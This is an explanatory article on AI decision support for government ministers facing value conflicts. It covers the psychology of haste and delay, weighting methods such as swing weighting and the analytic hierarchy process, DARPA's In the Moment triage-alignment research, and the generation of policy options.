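# Using AI to help government leaders decide when their values conflict

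## Value conflict, haste and delay in government decisions

AI decision support for government leaders uses AI systems to inform choices that presidents, ministers and other senior officials still make themselves. It may help leaders work out what they care about, draft options, or estimate the effects of each option. The subject draws on operations research, where analysts developed formal methods for comparing options, and political psychology, which studies how leaders decide under pressure. More recently, it has also drawn on research on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text to answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

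This kind of support is hardest to give when leaders want different things and no option delivers all of them. Such decisions end up at the top of a government. Keith Hennessey, who directed the National Economic Council under President George W. Bush, explains in the Bush Center's *The Essentials of Making Presidential Decisions* (2017) that when a decision is easy, the advisers agree on the answer and it never reaches the president.

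### Facts and values

In a hypothetical case, an infectious disease is spreading through a country, and the cabinet has asked its health, education and finance ministers to decide how to respond. They can close schools, close workplaces and compensate the owners, pay for mass testing, or combine these measures. Every option trades off deaths, lost schooling and public cost. The health minister worries most about deaths, the education minister about children who fall behind and never catch up, and the finance minister about debt that later governments must repay.

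A value conflict is a disagreement about what matters more, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose the health minister believes that closing schools would slow the disease a good deal, while the education minister thinks that children would simply mix elsewhere. They disagree about a fact, and figures from a region that has already closed its schools could resolve or at least narrow their disagreement. If they accept the same estimates of deaths prevented and schooling lost but still disagree about whether to close, they have a value conflict, and more data from the region will not end it. One person can also have a value conflict, as when the health minister reflects that children who lose a year of school tend to become less healthy adults.

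In real disputes, questions of fact and value are hard to separate, partly because people bend their view of the facts to suit their values. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, call this motivated bias, a distortion that arises because a leader has a psychological stake in seeing things a certain way. Leaders in an international crisis, for example, want to avoid both war and the loss of prestige that comes with backing down. In *Rationality at the Brink* (1978), the political scientist Jack Snyder argued that when circumstances are ambiguous, leaders suppress this conflict by picturing the situation so that both aims seem to favor the same action. He interpreted President Kennedy's reasoning in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. An education minister who did the same when torn between saving lives and keeping schools open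 would come to believe that closing schools saves nobody. Better estimates might correct that belief, but the minister would then still have to choose between the two aims.

### Value complexity

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University who studied how American presidents decide, called this problem value complexity. In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, George (1986) explains that an important decision affects many values, including the national interest, ideology, and the leader's own political standing, and that the leader has no single measure that covers them all. He distinguished value complexity from uncertainty, which is a lack of information about the situation and about what each option would do. A leader with perfect information would have no uncertainty but would still face value complexity.

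George describes three ways a leader can respond to a value conflict. The leader can resolve it by inventing an option that serves every value at stake. The ministers might find, for instance, that better ventilation and regular testing keep schools open and hold infections down at a cost the finance minister can accept. If no such option exists, the leader can accept the conflict and decide how much of one value to give up for another. Or the leader can avoid the conflict, using psychological or bureaucratic devices to escape deciding which course is best. The ministers would be avoiding it if they sent the matter to yet another committee, or persuaded themselves that the value they were about to sacrifice had never mattered much.

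Accepting a trade-off between values is hard, and Renshon and Renshon collect several reasons from research on how people choose. Comparing unlike things is difficult, so people simplify, often by eliminating options on one criterion at a time, such as deaths or cost. Ministers who worked this way would first reject every package above some limit on deaths. They would reject a package just over the limit without considering that it saved most of a school year. Giving up something important also hurts, and people ease the discomfort by exaggerating the merits of what they chose. Merely making some comparisons provokes outrage. A finance minister who publicly states how much money a life is worth breaks a taboo, even though every package implies some such figure.

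The milder forms of avoidance have defenders. Governments sometimes favour one value for a few years and then the other, or give separate institutions the job of protecting each value. De Graaf (2025) weighs the advantages and disadvantages of such coping strategies in *Value-Based Governance*. The ministries in the example are one such arrangement. Separate departments for health, education and finance give each concern an advocate, and for most of the year they spare the cabinet from ranking the three. In an epidemic the cabinet must rank them, because closing the schools is a single decision that affects every department.

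George's analysis starts from a president with advisers, whereas the three ministers must decide together. Hermann, Stein and colleagues (2001), in *Resolve, Accept, or Avoid*, apply the same three terms to disagreement between members of a group. Members who prize harmony tend to avoid conflict, and they settle early on whatever option an authoritative colleague puts forward, without seriously comparing it with another. Under a unanimity rule, members must resolve their differences to reach a decision. Under majority rule, they can accept conflict, because one faction's option can win while the others still disagree. Hermann and colleagues expect deadlock when a group has no agreed rule for settling disputes and its members feel bound to fight for their own agencies.

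Officials may also settle the conflict before it reaches the leaders. Renshon and Renshon describe how agencies bargain with one another in advance to reduce uncertainty and protect their standing. As a result, the executive sees fewer options, and the people in the room are already committed to one of them. Ministers could receive a single compromise package and never learn what their departments gave up to get it.

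### How stress leads to haste and delay

The best-known account of what happens to people who face such a choice is the conflict theory of decision making, which the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann set out in 1977. It starts from the idea that a serious choice is itself stressful. *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model* (Urieta, Aluja and colleagues, 2021) summarises the causes of this stress: people fear the losses that the chosen option might bring, and they fear for their reputation and self-esteem if the decision goes wrong.

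In the theory, how people respond to that stress depends on hope and time. *Coping with serious threat*, a study of attitudes to the nuclear arms race, explains that hope comes first. People who have lost hope of finding a good option stop looking and defend themselves against the problem by putting the decision off, passing it to someone else, or bolstering, which means talking up one option and talking down its rivals until the choice feels easy. People who still have hope but believe that time has run out fall into what Janis called hypervigilance. They search frantically, switch between options, and seize on whatever promises immediate relief. People with hope and enough time can choose carefully, which the theory calls vigilance.

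Vigilant decision making is demanding. In Janis and Mann's account, vigilant decision makers consider a wide range of options and all the aims they want to serve. They weigh what could go wrong with each option, search for new information, and take it into account even when it is unwelcome. Before committing themselves, they review the consequences again, and they plan how to carry out the decision and what to do if it fails.

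Laboratory experiments suggest that time pressure and fear can make people decide less carefully. In one by Mann and Tan, reported by Renshon and Renshon, two groups had the same time for a task, but the experimenters told one group it would have to hurry. That group produced fewer alternatives and gave less thought to consequences, so believing that time was short was enough to make people less thorough. In other experiments, people threatened with an electric shock tended to answer before considering the available alternatives. George adds that leaders under acute stress may overlook some of the conflicting values at stake. A frightened cabinet might, for example, see a decision as purely medical and miss the other values involved.

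Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Janis and Mann's model implies that people process information most carefully under moderate stress. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) tested this with questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded plants or were planning to. Of four measures of vigilance, only the number of alternatives considered showed this pattern, and only weakly. Historical cases are mixed. George cites detailed studies of international crises in which the quality of decisions held up or even improved. But a Kennedy administration official told him that two members of the president's advisory group became passive and unable to do their jobs during the missile crisis, and that colleagues took over their duties. The model is hard to test on such cases because historians cannot measure how much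 stress a past leader felt. It is therefore safer to use as a list of failures to watch for than as a forecast of how a given minister will behave.

Urieta and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire on decision styles to 1,562 students and members of the public in Spain. People who said they were prone to panicky choices also tended to say that they procrastinate and leave decisions to others, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.47. These are ordinary people's reports about themselves, and ministers may differ. Still, the pattern fits the idea that rushing and stalling both relieve the same discomfort. A government can easily do one after the other, putting off a decision for weeks and then making it in a panic over a weekend.

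Skipping some careful steps is not always a mistake. Renshon and Renshon note that George came to doubt that sound decisions always need vigilance. A leader may have good reasons to steer a discussion away from options that earlier analysis has ruled out, as George thought Kennedy had in 1962. Haste therefore should not be defined by the number of hours spent. A decision is hasty if leaders make it before doing available checks that they had the time and resources for and that could have changed the outcome. It is stalled if they put it off when further delay would do more harm than further analysis would do good.

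By this definition, ministers who close schools within an hour are hasty if they could have learned from a phone call to the hospitals that admissions were already falling, but not if the only outstanding study would take a month and infections are doubling every few days. The decision has stalled if they spend a fourth week waiting for a refined forecast that could not change their choice.

*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes British policies made in haste. More than once during her years in government, Gilbert saw a handful of men in a Downing Street room produce a policy overnight to be announced in the morning. Her main example predates her time there. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service in two and paid 21 private companies partly according to whether offenders stayed out of trouble. It acted quickly, without a pilot and despite objections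 from probation staff. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive and do not show which provider was responsible for any improvement, so the contracts paid for a result that nobody could properly measure. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. The ministry could have run a pilot, and staff could have explained the problem with the data. Gilbert is arguing for new tools and has chosen a case that suits her argument, but a determined minister could ignore a computer's warning as readily as a probation officer's.

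### Three families of tool

Scoring methods are the simplest form of help. Users list their criteria and score each option on every criterion, say from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). They then give each criterion a weight, which is a number for how much going from worst to best on that criterion matters compared with doing so on the others. For each option, the software multiplies the scores by the weights and adds up the results. If the health and education ministers enter the same scores but different weights, and get different top options, they learn that they disagree about values.

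Simulation with optimisation starts with a model of how the world works. In the epidemic, the model would contain equations for how people infect one another, how closures change their contacts, and what the closures cost. A search program runs the model on thousands of combinations of measures and discards any that another combination matches or beats on everything the ministers care about. The ministers must still choose among the remaining combinations. The tool can find a combination that no department had thought of, but its results can be no more accurate than the equations.

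Language-model advisers work in ordinary prose. An official can ask one to summarise the evidence, draft options, attack a proposal, or explain how the education minister's position might look to the finance minister. They need far less preparation than a simulation and can help at every stage of a decision. However, their priorities are harder to inspect than those in a scoring exercise, which states its weights as numbers. A language model's priorities may show only in which option it lists first or which drawback it leaves out. Analysts can also combine these types of tool, for example by having a language model write the code for a simulation.

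Governments have used scoring methods the longest. A British committee on radioactive waste scored its options against weighted criteria before recommending deep burial in 2006, and the technique is familiar in infrastructure and environmental planning. Officials and expert committees usually do the scoring, and ministers see the result. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers saw projections from epidemiologists' simulations directly as they decided on lockdowns. Epidemiologists mostly used those simulations to compare scenarios that people had written. Automated search for the best combination is more common in technical fields such as water planning.

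As of late 2026, there is little public record of language models being used in senior government decisions. During the presidential transition of 2024–25, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a detailed proposal in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*. They complained that the council still ran on Word documents and PowerPoint slides. They wanted it to adapt a language model to records of past policy debates, combine it with intelligence estimates, and have it draft menus of options and questions for each department. Experts would still do the analysis. An obvious weakness is that leaders under stress already fall back on solutions that worked before, as George observed, and a model adapted to old memos could strengthen the habit. The paper is also only a proposal and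 does not show that the council adopted such a system. In November 2026 Gilbert was still arguing for new tools in British policymaking, which suggests that they were not yet routine there. Individual leaders do experiment with chatbots. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked them for a second opinion.

These decisions differ from automated decisions about individuals, such as whether a person qualifies for a benefit. Pardo and Bray (2023) explain the difference in *Decision-Making and AI in Public Service*. Where law and policy prescribe what an official may decide, an agency can compare officials working alone with officials who have an AI system, and check whether decisions are consistent and faster. Decisions on matters such as public health or economic growth have no agreed target, so this comparison cannot show that the system picked the right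 option. For these, Pardo and Bray call for pilots, and for decision makers who can challenge the model and its data.

### The case for and against

Supporters of these tools argue that software can draft far more policy packages than tired staff in three departments can, including some that officials would have bargained away before ministers saw them. They say that showing the consequences clearly lets ministers see what they would sacrifice under each package, which makes the conflict harder to avoid. Checks that once took a month could, in their view, be finished in the time ministers have, so fewer decisions would need to be hasty. Ministers could also have the software argue against an emerging consensus when junior officials would keep quiet to protect their chances of promotion.

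Critics reply that a system may tilt the options towards values that come from its training or its designers' choice of criteria. A ranking with decimal places can make guesses about an unfamiliar disease look like measurements. Busy leaders may gradually come to defer to the system on questions that are theirs to judge. If a decision goes badly, the minister and the software's makers can blame each other, and the families of those who died may find that nobody is held responsible.

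## Finding out what the leaders want and how strongly

Software can show ministers what they would sacrifice under each package only if it has a list of what they value. Ministers rarely supply one. Instead, they talk about protecting the vulnerable, getting the country through and being careful with public money. Somebody has to turn those aims into separate criteria for judging the options, then find out how much each criterion matters to the ministers.

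### From broad aims to criteria

Analysts usually start by asking leaders why they want something. The education minister wants schools to stay open because children who miss lessons fall behind. The criterion is therefore lost schooling, which also happens when schools are open but half the teachers are ill. The health minister wants fewer infections, mainly because infections kill people. Listing both infections and deaths as criteria would count the same harm twice and make packages that cut infections look better than they should.

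To test whether two items overlap, the analyst can ask whether the leader would still care about one if the other stayed fixed. A health minister might still care about infections if the number of deaths stayed the same, perhaps because some survivors stay ill for months. In that case, long-term illness belongs on the list and infections still do not. Deaths and long-term illness may rise and fall together, but both belong on the list if the minister cares about each for its own sake.

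A language model can speed this up by reading speeches and cabinet papers, proposing a list of criteria and asking the follow-up questions. Any criterion it leaves out gets a weight of zero by default, so ministers need to check the list before they see any ranking based on it. In the example, they settle on three criteria: deaths, weeks of schooling lost by the average pupil, and cost to the government.

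They must also settle whose values the exercise should capture. The law comes first, because ministers may not trade away what it protects. If disabled pupils have a legal right to support, ministers must reject any package that removes it, however well the package does on everything else. Within those limits, the choice belongs to the ministers, because they hold the office and will answer for the result. George counted a leader's own political standing among the values a decision affects, and ministers who care about theirs would do better to admit it than to hide it in a criterion called "public confidence".

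Ministers can treat public opinion as information and still apply their own weights, or they can adopt the public's weights because they see themselves as its delegates. Both views have a long history in democratic thought. The interviewer has to know which one the ministers hold, because "how much does this matter to you?" and "how much does this matter to voters?" will get different answers.

### Swing weighting

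Swing weighting produces the weights that scoring methods need by asking about specific improvements. Suppose that across the packages under consideration, deaths range from 9,000 to 3,000, lost schooling from six weeks to none, and cost from £25 billion to £1 billion. The analyst asks the finance minister to imagine a package that is worst on all three criteria, and then asks which one the minister would move to its best level if only one could change.

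The finance minister picks cost, and that swing gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how much the other two swings are worth by comparison. The minister gives 60 points to preventing 6,000 deaths and 40 to saving six weeks of school. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives the weights.

| Criterion | Worst | Best | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cost | £25bn | £1bn | 100 | 0.5 |
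| Deaths | 9,000 | 3,000 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Lost schooling | 6 weeks | 0 weeks | 40 | 0.2 |

These answers have consequences that the minister may not have noticed. If each pound, each death and each week of school counts the same wherever it falls in its range, preventing 6,000 deaths is worth 60 per cent of £24 billion, which is £14.4 billion, or £2.4 million a death. Saving a week of school is worth £1.6 billion, as much as preventing 667 deaths. A minister who finds the last figure appalling can revise the points. Cutting schooling from 40 points to 10 would lower it to 167 deaths. Software can do this arithmetic while the minister is still in the room, and that is probably its most useful addition to the method.

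The weights depend on the ranges. Suppose officials discover that the most expensive package is illegal, and the next most expensive costs £13 billion. The cost swing is now £12 billion instead of £24 billion, so at the minister's rate it gets 50 points. The weights become 0.33 for cost, 0.40 for deaths and 0.27 for schooling. Cost falls from first place to second, although the minister's values haven't changed. If the software kept the old weights with the new range, it would halve the implied value of preventing a death, to £1.2 million, without anyone having decided to do so.

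For the same reason, asking ministers whether lives matter more than money is a poor way to get weights. The finance minister would surely say lives, but can consistently give cost the largest weight here, because the minister is comparing a particular number of lives with a particular sum.

### The analytic hierarchy process

Ministers may find it easier to compare two things at a time than to hand out points. In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980, the minister says which of each pair of criteria matters more and by how much. The scale runs from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 3 slightly more, 5 clearly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more, with even numbers for judgments in between.

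Suppose the finance minister rates cost against deaths at 2, cost against schooling at 3, and deaths against schooling at 2. The software puts these ratings in a grid, with the reciprocals (½, ⅓ and ½) for the reverse comparisons. It divides each number by its column's total, then averages each row. The resulting weights are about 0.54 for cost, 0.30 for deaths and 0.16 for schooling.

The minister's answers are slightly inconsistent. If cost counts twice as much as deaths, and deaths twice as much as schooling, cost should count four times as much as schooling, but the minister said three. The consistency ratio measures how inconsistent the answers are. For each criterion, the software multiplies the numbers in its row by the corresponding weights, adds up the products and divides the sum by the criterion's own weight. The average of these results, written λ, equals the number of criteria,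 *n*, if the answers are perfectly consistent and is higher if they are not. The consistency index is (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1), and dividing it by the typical index for random answers, which is 0.58 for three criteria, gives the ratio. By convention, analysts accept a ratio of up to 0.1.

The finance minister's ratio is about 0.01, so the small inconsistency does no harm. A minister who rated cost at 2 against deaths, deaths at 2 against schooling and schooling at 2 against cost would get three equal weights and a ratio of 0.43. Someone who cared about all three equally would get the same weights, so only the ratio shows the contradiction. But the ratio detects only contradictions, and a minister can answer consistently while misunderstanding the question. This is easy to do when the question asks about "importance" without giving ranges.

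*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (Han, Benamara and Zaraté, 2026) tested whether language models could do all this themselves. Four models worked through the whole procedure on legal questions, from choosing criteria to picking an answer. For comparison, the researchers trained pairs of law students to do the same. This proved hard for people too, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of human judgements as invalid or inconsistent, which left 60 questions in the test.

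The procedure helped the strongest model and hurt weaker ones. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3 per cent of the questions correctly without it and 78.3 per cent with it. Its accuracy rose to 81.7 per cent when software split the task among several copies of the model with different roles, but fell to 61.7 per cent when the researchers designed the roles by hand. Mistral, a smaller model, dropped from 68.3 per cent to 43.3 per cent when it took the procedure one step at a time. The test had only 60 questions, so GPT-4o-mini's best gain was about five more correct answers. All four models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which may follow long instructions better.

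GPT-4o-mini chose criteria most like the students' when it worked step by step, but its final answers agreed with theirs more often when it had the whole procedure in a single instruction (80 per cent against 61 per cent). A model can therefore reach the same answer as people for different reasons. That may not matter in a legal test with known answers, but ministers' decisions have none, and the ministers are supposed to supply the weights themselves. If the model fills in the comparisons, the cabinet gets a consistent account of the model's priorities rather than the ministers'. It is safer for the model to put the questions to the ministers, calculate the ratio and point out the clashes.

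### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Swing weighting and pairwise comparison rely on people describing their own values. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has been trying to infer people's values from the choices they make in test cases, and then to build AI systems that make the choices those people would make.

DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*, asked for algorithms that could take over difficult decisions without human supervision. It defined these as decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists, such as which casualty to treat first. Without right answers, a system's accuracy can't be measured, so DARPA proposed to measure how closely its priorities match those of people who already make such decisions.

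The programme describes those priorities through decision-maker attributes, characteristics that shape what outcomes people prefer or how they decide. Researchers measure them with probes, mostly questions that force a choice between a few actions. They put the same probes to the algorithm and calculate an alignment score, notionally from 0 (no match) to 1 (full match). Researchers don't yet know which attributes matter most. DARPA said in its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written for companies bidding for related work, that it had no agreed set and wanted research to find attributes that predict trust.

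*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 62 triage scenarios for the programme. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the possible answers as high or low on one of six attributes.

| Attribute | What a person high on it tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
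| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Accept a somewhat lower expected benefit for a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well, such as someone hurt while helping others | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Save the most people, even by withholding care from those unlikely to benefit | 21 |

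*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates its software with a scenario in which a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are worse. A language model with no further instructions treated the thief first. When told to act as someone who gives great weight to moral desert, or what people deserve, it treated the other patient.

Hu and colleagues found that a written description of the attribute was often enough to steer a model this way. To get steadier results, they asked the model each question five times as a person high on the attribute and five times as a person low on it, then counted the low answers against the high ones. Without instructions, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, had matched the labels about half the time. With this method, it chose the right answer for 83.0 per cent of high targets and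 86.4 per cent of low ones. Another model, Falcon, barely improved overall.

Those figures come from a small, imperfect test. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported frequent labelling errors in the test's 62 scenarios, corrected them and expanded the set to 200. They also had models list and weigh the relevant facts before choosing. With that method, GPT-4o followed high targets 90.5 per cent of the time and low targets 68.0 per cent. A model may therefore represent people who care little about fairness, for example, less well than those who care a great deal.

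### Matching options to a profile

Real people have several attributes at once, and *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also funded by DARPA, presents a method that takes them into account together. The user writes a target profile that gives each attribute a number from 0 to 1. For each attribute, the language model reads a definition and five similar worked examples, then scores every option, writing out its reasoning before each score. An ordinary distance formula then selects the option whose scores are closest to the profile.

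Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for risk aversion and 0.3 for protocol focus. The language model scores one treatment plan at 0.9 and 0.6, and another at 0.6 and 0.3. The software measures each plan's distance from the profile as the square root of the summed squared differences. This is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32, for the first plan and √(0.2² + 0²), or 0.20, for the second, so the software picks the second. Because the model only supplies scores, a person can see which score led to the choice, and can change the profile without running the model again.

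The method was only modestly accurate when Adams and colleagues tested it on moral questions from an internet forum and on ratings of chatbot answers. With small models, it found the closest answer about 55 or 56 per cent of the time across all possible profiles, when random choice would be right about half the time. A model with 70 billion parameters reached 58.9 per cent on the moral questions and 68.4 per cent on the chatbot ratings. Describing the whole profile to the model and letting it choose worked less well, especially with many attributes. The method also treated every attribute as equally important, so it could not have represented the finance minister's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The researchers left uneven weights to future work.

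### What the trials found

Kitware, an American software company that built some of the algorithms, summarised the programme's first phase in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Kitware reports that its aligned systems outperformed versions without the attributes and that people gave them higher trust ratings, but it gives no percentages.

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team, reports tests with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The team measured four attributes: how far each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured members of their own unit, protected their own safety, and searched for new casualties instead of staying with current ones. Participants then reviewed decisions made by aligned and unaligned systems and said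 which they would rather delegate to. They picked the aligned system over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices. Their answers to the written questions also predicted whom they treated and evacuated first in virtual reality, which is some evidence that the attributes describe more than how people answer questionnaires.

Alignment had a weaker link with trust. The correlation between the alignment score and participants' trust ratings was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. DARPA's original goals for this link, which used a slightly different statistic, were 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second.

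The second phase began in April 2025. It extends the work to cybersecurity, where keeping data secret can conflict with keeping a system running, and to people whose attributes favour opposing choices. A medic who values both moral desert and saving the most lives faces this conflict when the patient with more to gain from treatment is a thief. Kitware has the software predict how relevant each attribute is to the case. The main goal is to raise preference for delegation from 60 to 85 per cent.

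In DARPA's call, both numbers are targets for how often triage professionals prefer an aligned algorithm to one that ignores their attributes. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead presents the goal as raising the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. These are different measures, because a medic could prefer the aligned algorithm every time and still want a human to decide. The 85 per cent that McVay and colleagues measured is also a rate of preference between algorithms.

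Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) also tried the approach, in trials at two military bases in October 2025. It told participants only after the exercise that the "medic" they had been assessing was an AI. Dstl's account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, does not include results.

### From triage to the cabinet

A cabinet handling an epidemic meets most of DARPA's conditions for a difficult decision: high stakes, poor information, little time and experts who disagree. Some of the method transfers well. Ministers who struggle to state their priorities might reveal them by choosing between short invented cases, such as two packages where one has 500 more deaths but three more weeks of school. Scoring the options separately from making the final selection would also let a minister see where a recommendation came from.

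Other parts transfer badly. Measuring distance from a profile works for traits, because a medic can be too cautious or too bold, but not for deaths, where fewer is always better. A cabinet would therefore still need weights for outcomes. Medics also make similar decisions repeatedly, which gives researchers many comparable cases, whereas a minister may face only one epidemic in a career. Finally, each trial matched a system to one person, but the three ministers must decide together.

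In the Moment also has a different purpose, because it is about handing decisions over, and ministers are meant to keep theirs. McVay and colleagues mention helping decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action only as a possible direction for future research. A close match also does not make a decision good. One of the attributes in their trial was favouring casualties from one's own unit, and a system aligned with a medic who does this will do it too. A minister might likewise feel most comfortable with an adviser that quietly favoured the minister's home region.

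### Preferences that form under questioning

Every method so far depends on ministers already having priorities to find, which psychologists have long doubted. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over one with a small chance of a larger win, yet put a higher price on the second bet when asked what each was worth. They seem to have worked out a preference on the spot, and the form of the question affected the result. Few ministers have considered how many deaths would be as bad as losing a week of school. A figure they produce in ten minutes may depend heavily on the interviewer's wording, and even more so if the interviewer is a language model with its own bias.

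Decision analysts largely accept this and have changed how they work. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (2018), a tutorial based on projects for bodies such as the World Health Organization and the UK National Audit Office, treats drawing out policy makers' priorities as one of the field's main behavioural problems, and suggests models that work with incomplete preferences. The finance minister could say that the deaths swing is worth somewhere between 50 and 90 points, and the software would use the whole range in its calculations. The analyst can also ask the same question in two ways and show the minister where the answers differ. On this view, the interview helps ministers form a judgement, and the £2.4 million figure gives them something to react against. This seems to me to describe good practice, but it gives the interviewer more influence and makes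 it as important to record the questions as the answers.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some ministers will not say how many pounds preventing a death is worth. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a value that people hold sacred against an ordinary one such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a young boy or on other hospital needs. They condemned the administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought less of an administrator who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between the lives of two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, participants admired long deliberation.

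This is a problem for swing weighting, which requires a minister to deliberate over exchanges between money and lives, the kind that make observers suspicious. The usual defence is that every package puts a price on lives anyway. For example, a cabinet that rejects a £10 billion measure to prevent 1,000 deaths has declined to spend £10 million to prevent each one. But people who object to pricing lives may be objecting to the attitude it expresses, which this defence doesn't address.

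An analyst can sometimes respect the refusal. A minister might set a limit instead of a weight, for example by rejecting any package with more than 6,000 deaths, and then trade off the other outcomes. The analyst can also compare lives with lives, since the health service cannot spend the same money on both testing and cancer treatment. That turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, which people find easier to face, but the comparison is misleading unless the money would otherwise go to cancer treatment. An absolute refusal is hard to live by, because a minister who put preventing deaths above everything else would have to close every school for a year to prevent one more death, and hardly anyone would do that.

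### Leaders who prefer to stay vague

Even ministers who know their priorities may want to keep them private, often for sensible political reasons. A phrase like "a balanced approach" can hold a coalition together because each party can read its own priorities into it. A leaked spreadsheet that gives children's schooling a weight of 0.2 could end a minister's career. Committing to a number also leaves a minister less room to bargain with colleagues.

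When ministers stay vague, officials must guess what they want and may guess wrong, and colleagues cannot tell whether they disagree about values or only about forecasts. One compromise is to ask ministers only for as much precision as the decision needs. If the same package ranks first under any weights the finance minister could plausibly hold, nobody needs to know the exact weights. If the best package depends on whether schooling counts for more or less than a particular amount, the minister can settle that single point in private. No questioning technique will help with ministers who stay vague to avoid making the decision at all, which George called avoiding the conflict.

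### Simulated citizens

Ministers who want to weigh the public's priorities may have no time for a survey. Some researchers have suggested asking language models to answer as different kinds of citizens instead. A minister could get responses to a policy package from thousands of simulated parents, nurses and shopkeepers within a morning.

Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, tried something similar with transport policy. They had language models play representatives of communities in Chicago and Houston and vote on 27 policies that combined different bus fares, sales taxes and charges for drivers. The votes broadly resembled the recommendations of a standard travel model, though the simulated voters disliked taxes more. GPT-4o voted more decisively than Claude 3.5, and it preferred lower taxes and higher driver charges in Houston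 than in Chicago. These results are plausible, but the benchmark was a set of equations rather than a survey of Chicago residents.

Comparisons with real answers are less encouraging. Ravichandran and colleagues tested four language models on American opinion polls, with and without an instruction to answer as someone of a given region, education or income. With the instruction, the models' average accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 58.8 per cent. For the largest model, the instruction barely changed overall accuracy (58.6 per cent without it, 58.8 with it), and for people earning over $100,000 it cut accuracy from 70.0 to 56.4 per cent. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect model could not deduce a person's opinion from income alone, because people with the same income disagree.

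Supporters can fairly say that simulated citizens are meant for early drafts, to raise objections that three ministers would never think of. A simulated night-shift nurse might ask who will look after her children if the schools close, and that question is useful whatever its source. But to estimate how many nurses would accept the closure, the ministers need to ask real nurses. Even a rushed telephone poll of a few hundred people would give them a better estimate than a simulation.

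## Drawing up options and estimating their consequences

Weights help ministers choose only among the packages they are shown. If departments have already discarded the best package, ministers can't choose it, however carefully they are questioned about their values.

### Why leaders see too few options

In the US National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, options pass through three layers of committee. Assistant secretaries and specialists draft them, the deputy heads of the agencies refine them, and cabinet members review what remains before the national security adviser takes it to the president. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, Jim Thompson, who worked on the council's staff under Presidents Obama and Biden, argues that this gives each agency an effective veto. Officials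 quietly drop options that threaten the Defense Department's budget and rarely keep those that would upset the State Department. The president receives the recommendation that nobody blocked, which is usually a small change to existing policy.

Thompson wants the council to send the president several distinct options even when agencies object to some of them. He also suggests letting the council's own staff draft options and setting up small teams to challenge the prevailing view, like the intelligence agencies' "red cells". Obama's staff had already identified similar reforms, yet years later Thompson was still recommending them to Mike Waltz, then the new national security adviser. The main difficulty seems to be getting agencies to give up their veto over options.

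His account is based on his experience, not a count of lost options, but it fits the bargaining between agencies that Renshon and Renshon describe. Consensus also has advantages. Agencies are more willing to carry out a decision they agreed to, and sometimes they block an option because it would not work. An education ministry that calls a plan for home testing unworkable may know more about schools. Ministers could still see the plan, with the ministry's objection attached.

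### Four ways to lengthen the list

Unlike a government department, a language model has no budget to protect, and it can draft a tenth option as easily as the first. But if officials simply ask for "options", it is likely to produce familiar ones, because those are common in its training data. Officials will probably get more from the model by giving it narrower tasks.

Leaders can start by having an AI model search past cases for options. In April 2020, for example, Denmark reopened schools to younger children first and taught them in small groups, an option leaders would miss if they debated only whether schools should be open or closed. The model should also list the conditions that made each case work. One condition in Denmark was that Covid-19 rarely made young children seriously ill, which might not be true of a new strain of influenza.

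Officials can also ask the AI to vary one feature of a package at a time. If the leading package closes all schools nationwide for six weeks, the AI could draft one version that closes only secondary schools, another that closes schools only where hospitals are filling up, and a third that closes them for two weeks, with a review. Ministers can then compare each version with the original to see which feature causes most of the harm.

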